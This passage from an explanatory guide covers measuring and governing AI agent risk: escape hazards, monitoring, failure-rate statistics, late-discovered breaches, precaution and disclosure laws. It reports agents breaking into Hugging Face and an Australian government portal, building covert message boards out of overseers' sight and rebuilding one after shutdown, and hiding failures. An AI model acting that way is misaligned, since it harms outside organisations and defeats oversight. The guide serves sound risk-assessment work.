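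The developer can train an agent to make fewer forbidden attempts, and whoever runs the environment can limit what those attempts achieve. Halving either the number of attempts or the fraction that succeed halves the escape hazard. In 19 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, an environment meant to be isolated had an open connection to the internet, so securing the environment is a sensible place to start. But Reid and colleagues point out that a company has full control only over agents it governs itself. Once its agent works with other organisations' agents, those organisations hold some of the necessary controls.

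A monitor helps only when it is running. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning. The system was not running during the evaluations in which the break-in happened, but OpenAI's later tests suggest that it would have raised the alarm over 24 hours beforehand.

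### Updating the estimate

Suppose 20 companies start using the database agent, without any of these safeguards, and each gives it 50 tasks a day. After 20 working days, it has made one irreversible deletion in 20,000 tasks. The deletion rate in deployment probably differs from the rate in the test. At the test rate, 20,000 tasks would produce six deletions on average, and one or none would occur only 1.7% of the time. Adding the deployment results to the test record would give 4 deletions in 30,000 tasks, or 0.013%, but this estimate assumes that both share one rate.

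A common compromise is to give the test less weight. If each test episode counts as a tenth of a real task, the combined record is 1.3 deletions in 21,000 tasks, or 0.006%. Representing the uncertain rate by a gamma distribution, a standard choice for counts of rare events, gives the chance of a deletion in the next *m* tasks as

1 − [N/(N + m)]ᶠ,

where *f* is the number of failures in the combined record and *N* is the number of tasks. For a further 12,500 tasks at one company, this is 75% with the test at full weight and about 46% with the test at a tenth. The evaluator has to choose the weight by judgement, and should choose it before seeing the deployment results.

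Deployments still running are censored at today's date. A company that cancels after 12 days contributes 600 tasks, and the evaluator can treat it as censored if it left for an unrelated reason, such as a merger. If it left because the agent kept skipping backup checks, treating it as censored would overstate how representative the remaining companies are.

The evaluator should also sort failures by the agent's age and by calendar date. If failures become more common as each agent gets older, something may be building up in its memory or files. If failures rise at every company in the same week, regardless of the agents' ages, the cause is more likely to be an update. The evaluator can separate these explanations only if the agents start at different times, because agents that start together are all the same age on any given date.

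Checking the results every week creates another problem, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to deal with this. Suppose the 20 companies would accept a deletion rate of 0.003% but want to suspend the agent if the rate is 0.03%. The test tracks how many times more probable the results are under the higher rate than under the lower one. Each deletion multiplies this ratio by ten, and each safe task reduces it slightly. If the companies suspend the agent when the ratio reaches 20, two deletions in about the first 6,000 tasks would be enough, as would three in about the first 14,500. When the true rate is 0.003%, the chance of ever suspending the agent by mistake is at most 5%, however often the companies check.

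If the model, its tools or its users change, the evaluator should start a new count. The old record can still count at a reduced weight, as the test did. A repair also changes the system, but the evaluator should still take into account the failure that led to it. According to Singh, OpenAI's security staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face breach that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the vulnerability and resumed the evaluations. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board, and the agents set up another one. Singh recommends that a safety team see the findings of both research and security staff before any restart, and have the power to refuse it.

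### Failures that come to light late

All of this assumes the evaluator knows about the failures. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme.

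Bouke dates the breach to 18 June (19 June in Australia), its detection by OpenAI to 11 August and its disclosure to 24 September. The Australian government made the breach public that day, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Detection took 54 days and disclosure another 44. OpenAI added to the second delay by notifying the agency on 10 September through an email address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email until the next day. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

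Anyone estimating the rate of such breaches on 1 August would have counted the June runs as exposure and missed the breach. Late discovery can also lower the estimate for the database agent. Suppose its 20 companies have used it for 100 days, it leaks data in 0.03% of tasks, and each leak takes 54 days to discover. By then there have been 100,000 tasks and about 30 leaks, but the evaluator knows about only the 14 or so from the first 46 days. The estimated rate is 0.014%, less than half the true rate. The agent also appears to have become safer, because no leaks from the most recent 54 days have been discovered yet.

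If the delay is known, the evaluator can correct for it by counting failures and exposure from only the first 46 days, but often it isn't known. OpenAI found the Australian breach because the Hugging Face incident in July prompted a review of earlier runs. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the review identified activity affecting four Australian public bodies. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other firms then found similar incidents of their own, previously undiscovered or undisclosed. Without the July incident, some of these might never have been recorded.

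Developers can estimate how much a review misses by planting harmless imitations of the failure in the logs. If reviewers find 12 of 20, they probably miss about 40% of similar real cases, though real failures may be harder to spot. Concealment by the agent is a particular problem, and Bouke notes that it lowers the measured rates of both attempts and escapes.

Early reports can also misjudge the severity of a failure. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The evaluator should expect to reclassify some failures and keep enough of the record to do so.

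The estimated rate also depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Dividing a few known breaches by the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed gives a tiny rate. But an agent could break into an outside website only in runs with a route to the internet, and it had more reason to try when it couldn't find what it needed. OpenAI has not published the number of such runs. It has since added network restrictions and monitoring, so even a correct rate for June would not apply to its agents now.

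### Whether to tolerate any risk of ruin

Everything above depends on the tolerance, and some people argue that it should be zero for certain risks. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reason in *The Precautionary Principle* that repeatedly taking a risk whose hazard stays above zero makes ruin almost certain, and that no benefit can make up for ruin. They conclude that when the harm is irreversible and could spread worldwide, nobody should weigh costs against benefits, and whoever wants to take the risk has to show that it is safe. Their main example is genetically modified crops.

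They accept ordinary risk management for harms that stay local. Deleting a company's database is a local harm, so by their standard the company may tolerate some risk of it. But their point about repetition still applies, because a 1% annual risk accepted for 50 years becomes a 39% risk over the whole period.

Critics answer that no activity has zero hazard. Sunstein had already argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing. Taleb and colleagues reply that people look before they cross a road, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't end humanity. This reply addresses everyday risks, but not cases where waiting also endangers humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower technological progress can raise the total risk, even if it lowers the risk this year, because it means spending longer at each dangerous stage.

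Suppose a new technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, but would remove an existing threat with a 0.2% annual chance of causing one. Over a century, the risk of catastrophe is 9.5% with the technology and 18% without it. If these numbers are right, rejecting the technology because it carries some risk makes catastrophe more likely.

These risks are hard to estimate. By the rule of three, a few safe years are only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low, and nobody can run the thousands of trials needed to show that it is as low as 0.1%. Taleb and colleagues are therefore more convincing about the burden of proof than about zero tolerance for risk. Their critics also need evidence for their estimate of the danger of waiting, which is often just as hard to test.

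The database company is in a better position because it can measure both options. If its own staff permanently lose data in 2% of years, rejecting an agent with a 1.9% risk would not make the data safer. The company should first check that the 1.9% estimate doesn't depend on the assumption that backups and permissions fail independently.

### Reading a developer's risk report

State laws now require the largest developers to disclose some of this information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 15 days to report an incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start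 of 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws are meant for much larger harms than the loss of one company's data. As signed in 2025, California's law covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from misuse of a model's weights, and catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It would not cover an ordinary database deletion, and probably not the Australian breach either. The 15-day reporting deadline is counted from discovery, so a developer that took 54 days to notice an incident would not miss the deadline for that reason alone. A report must include the date and a short description of the incident, but it doesn't have to include the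 number of runs in which the same thing could have happened.

Much therefore still depends on what developers choose to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that in September 2026, after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had made thousands of edits to a public wiki, OpenAI acknowledged there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting too.

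Outside evaluation helps, but how much it helps depends on its terms. Singh notes that when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR also acknowledged that concern about losing future invitations had influenced its drafting, though it stood by its main conclusions.

A customer or regulator reading a developer's risk report can ask:

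- What counted as a failure, and did anyone try to repair the damage before calling it irreversible?
- How many attempts did the test include, in what unit, and what did the agent carry over between them?
- Does the stated risk apply to one task, one customer's year or all customers together?
- How many runs reached their limit, and did the agent know the limit?
- How many forbidden attempts did the environment block?
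- Could the agent have completed the task within its permissions, and did it have a working way to stop?
- When did each incident happen, when did the developer find it, and when did the people affected hear about it?
- Which versions of the model and its tools does the record cover, and what has changed since?
- Who can suspend the agent, who approves a restart, and on what evidence?
- What were outside evaluators not allowed to examine or publish?
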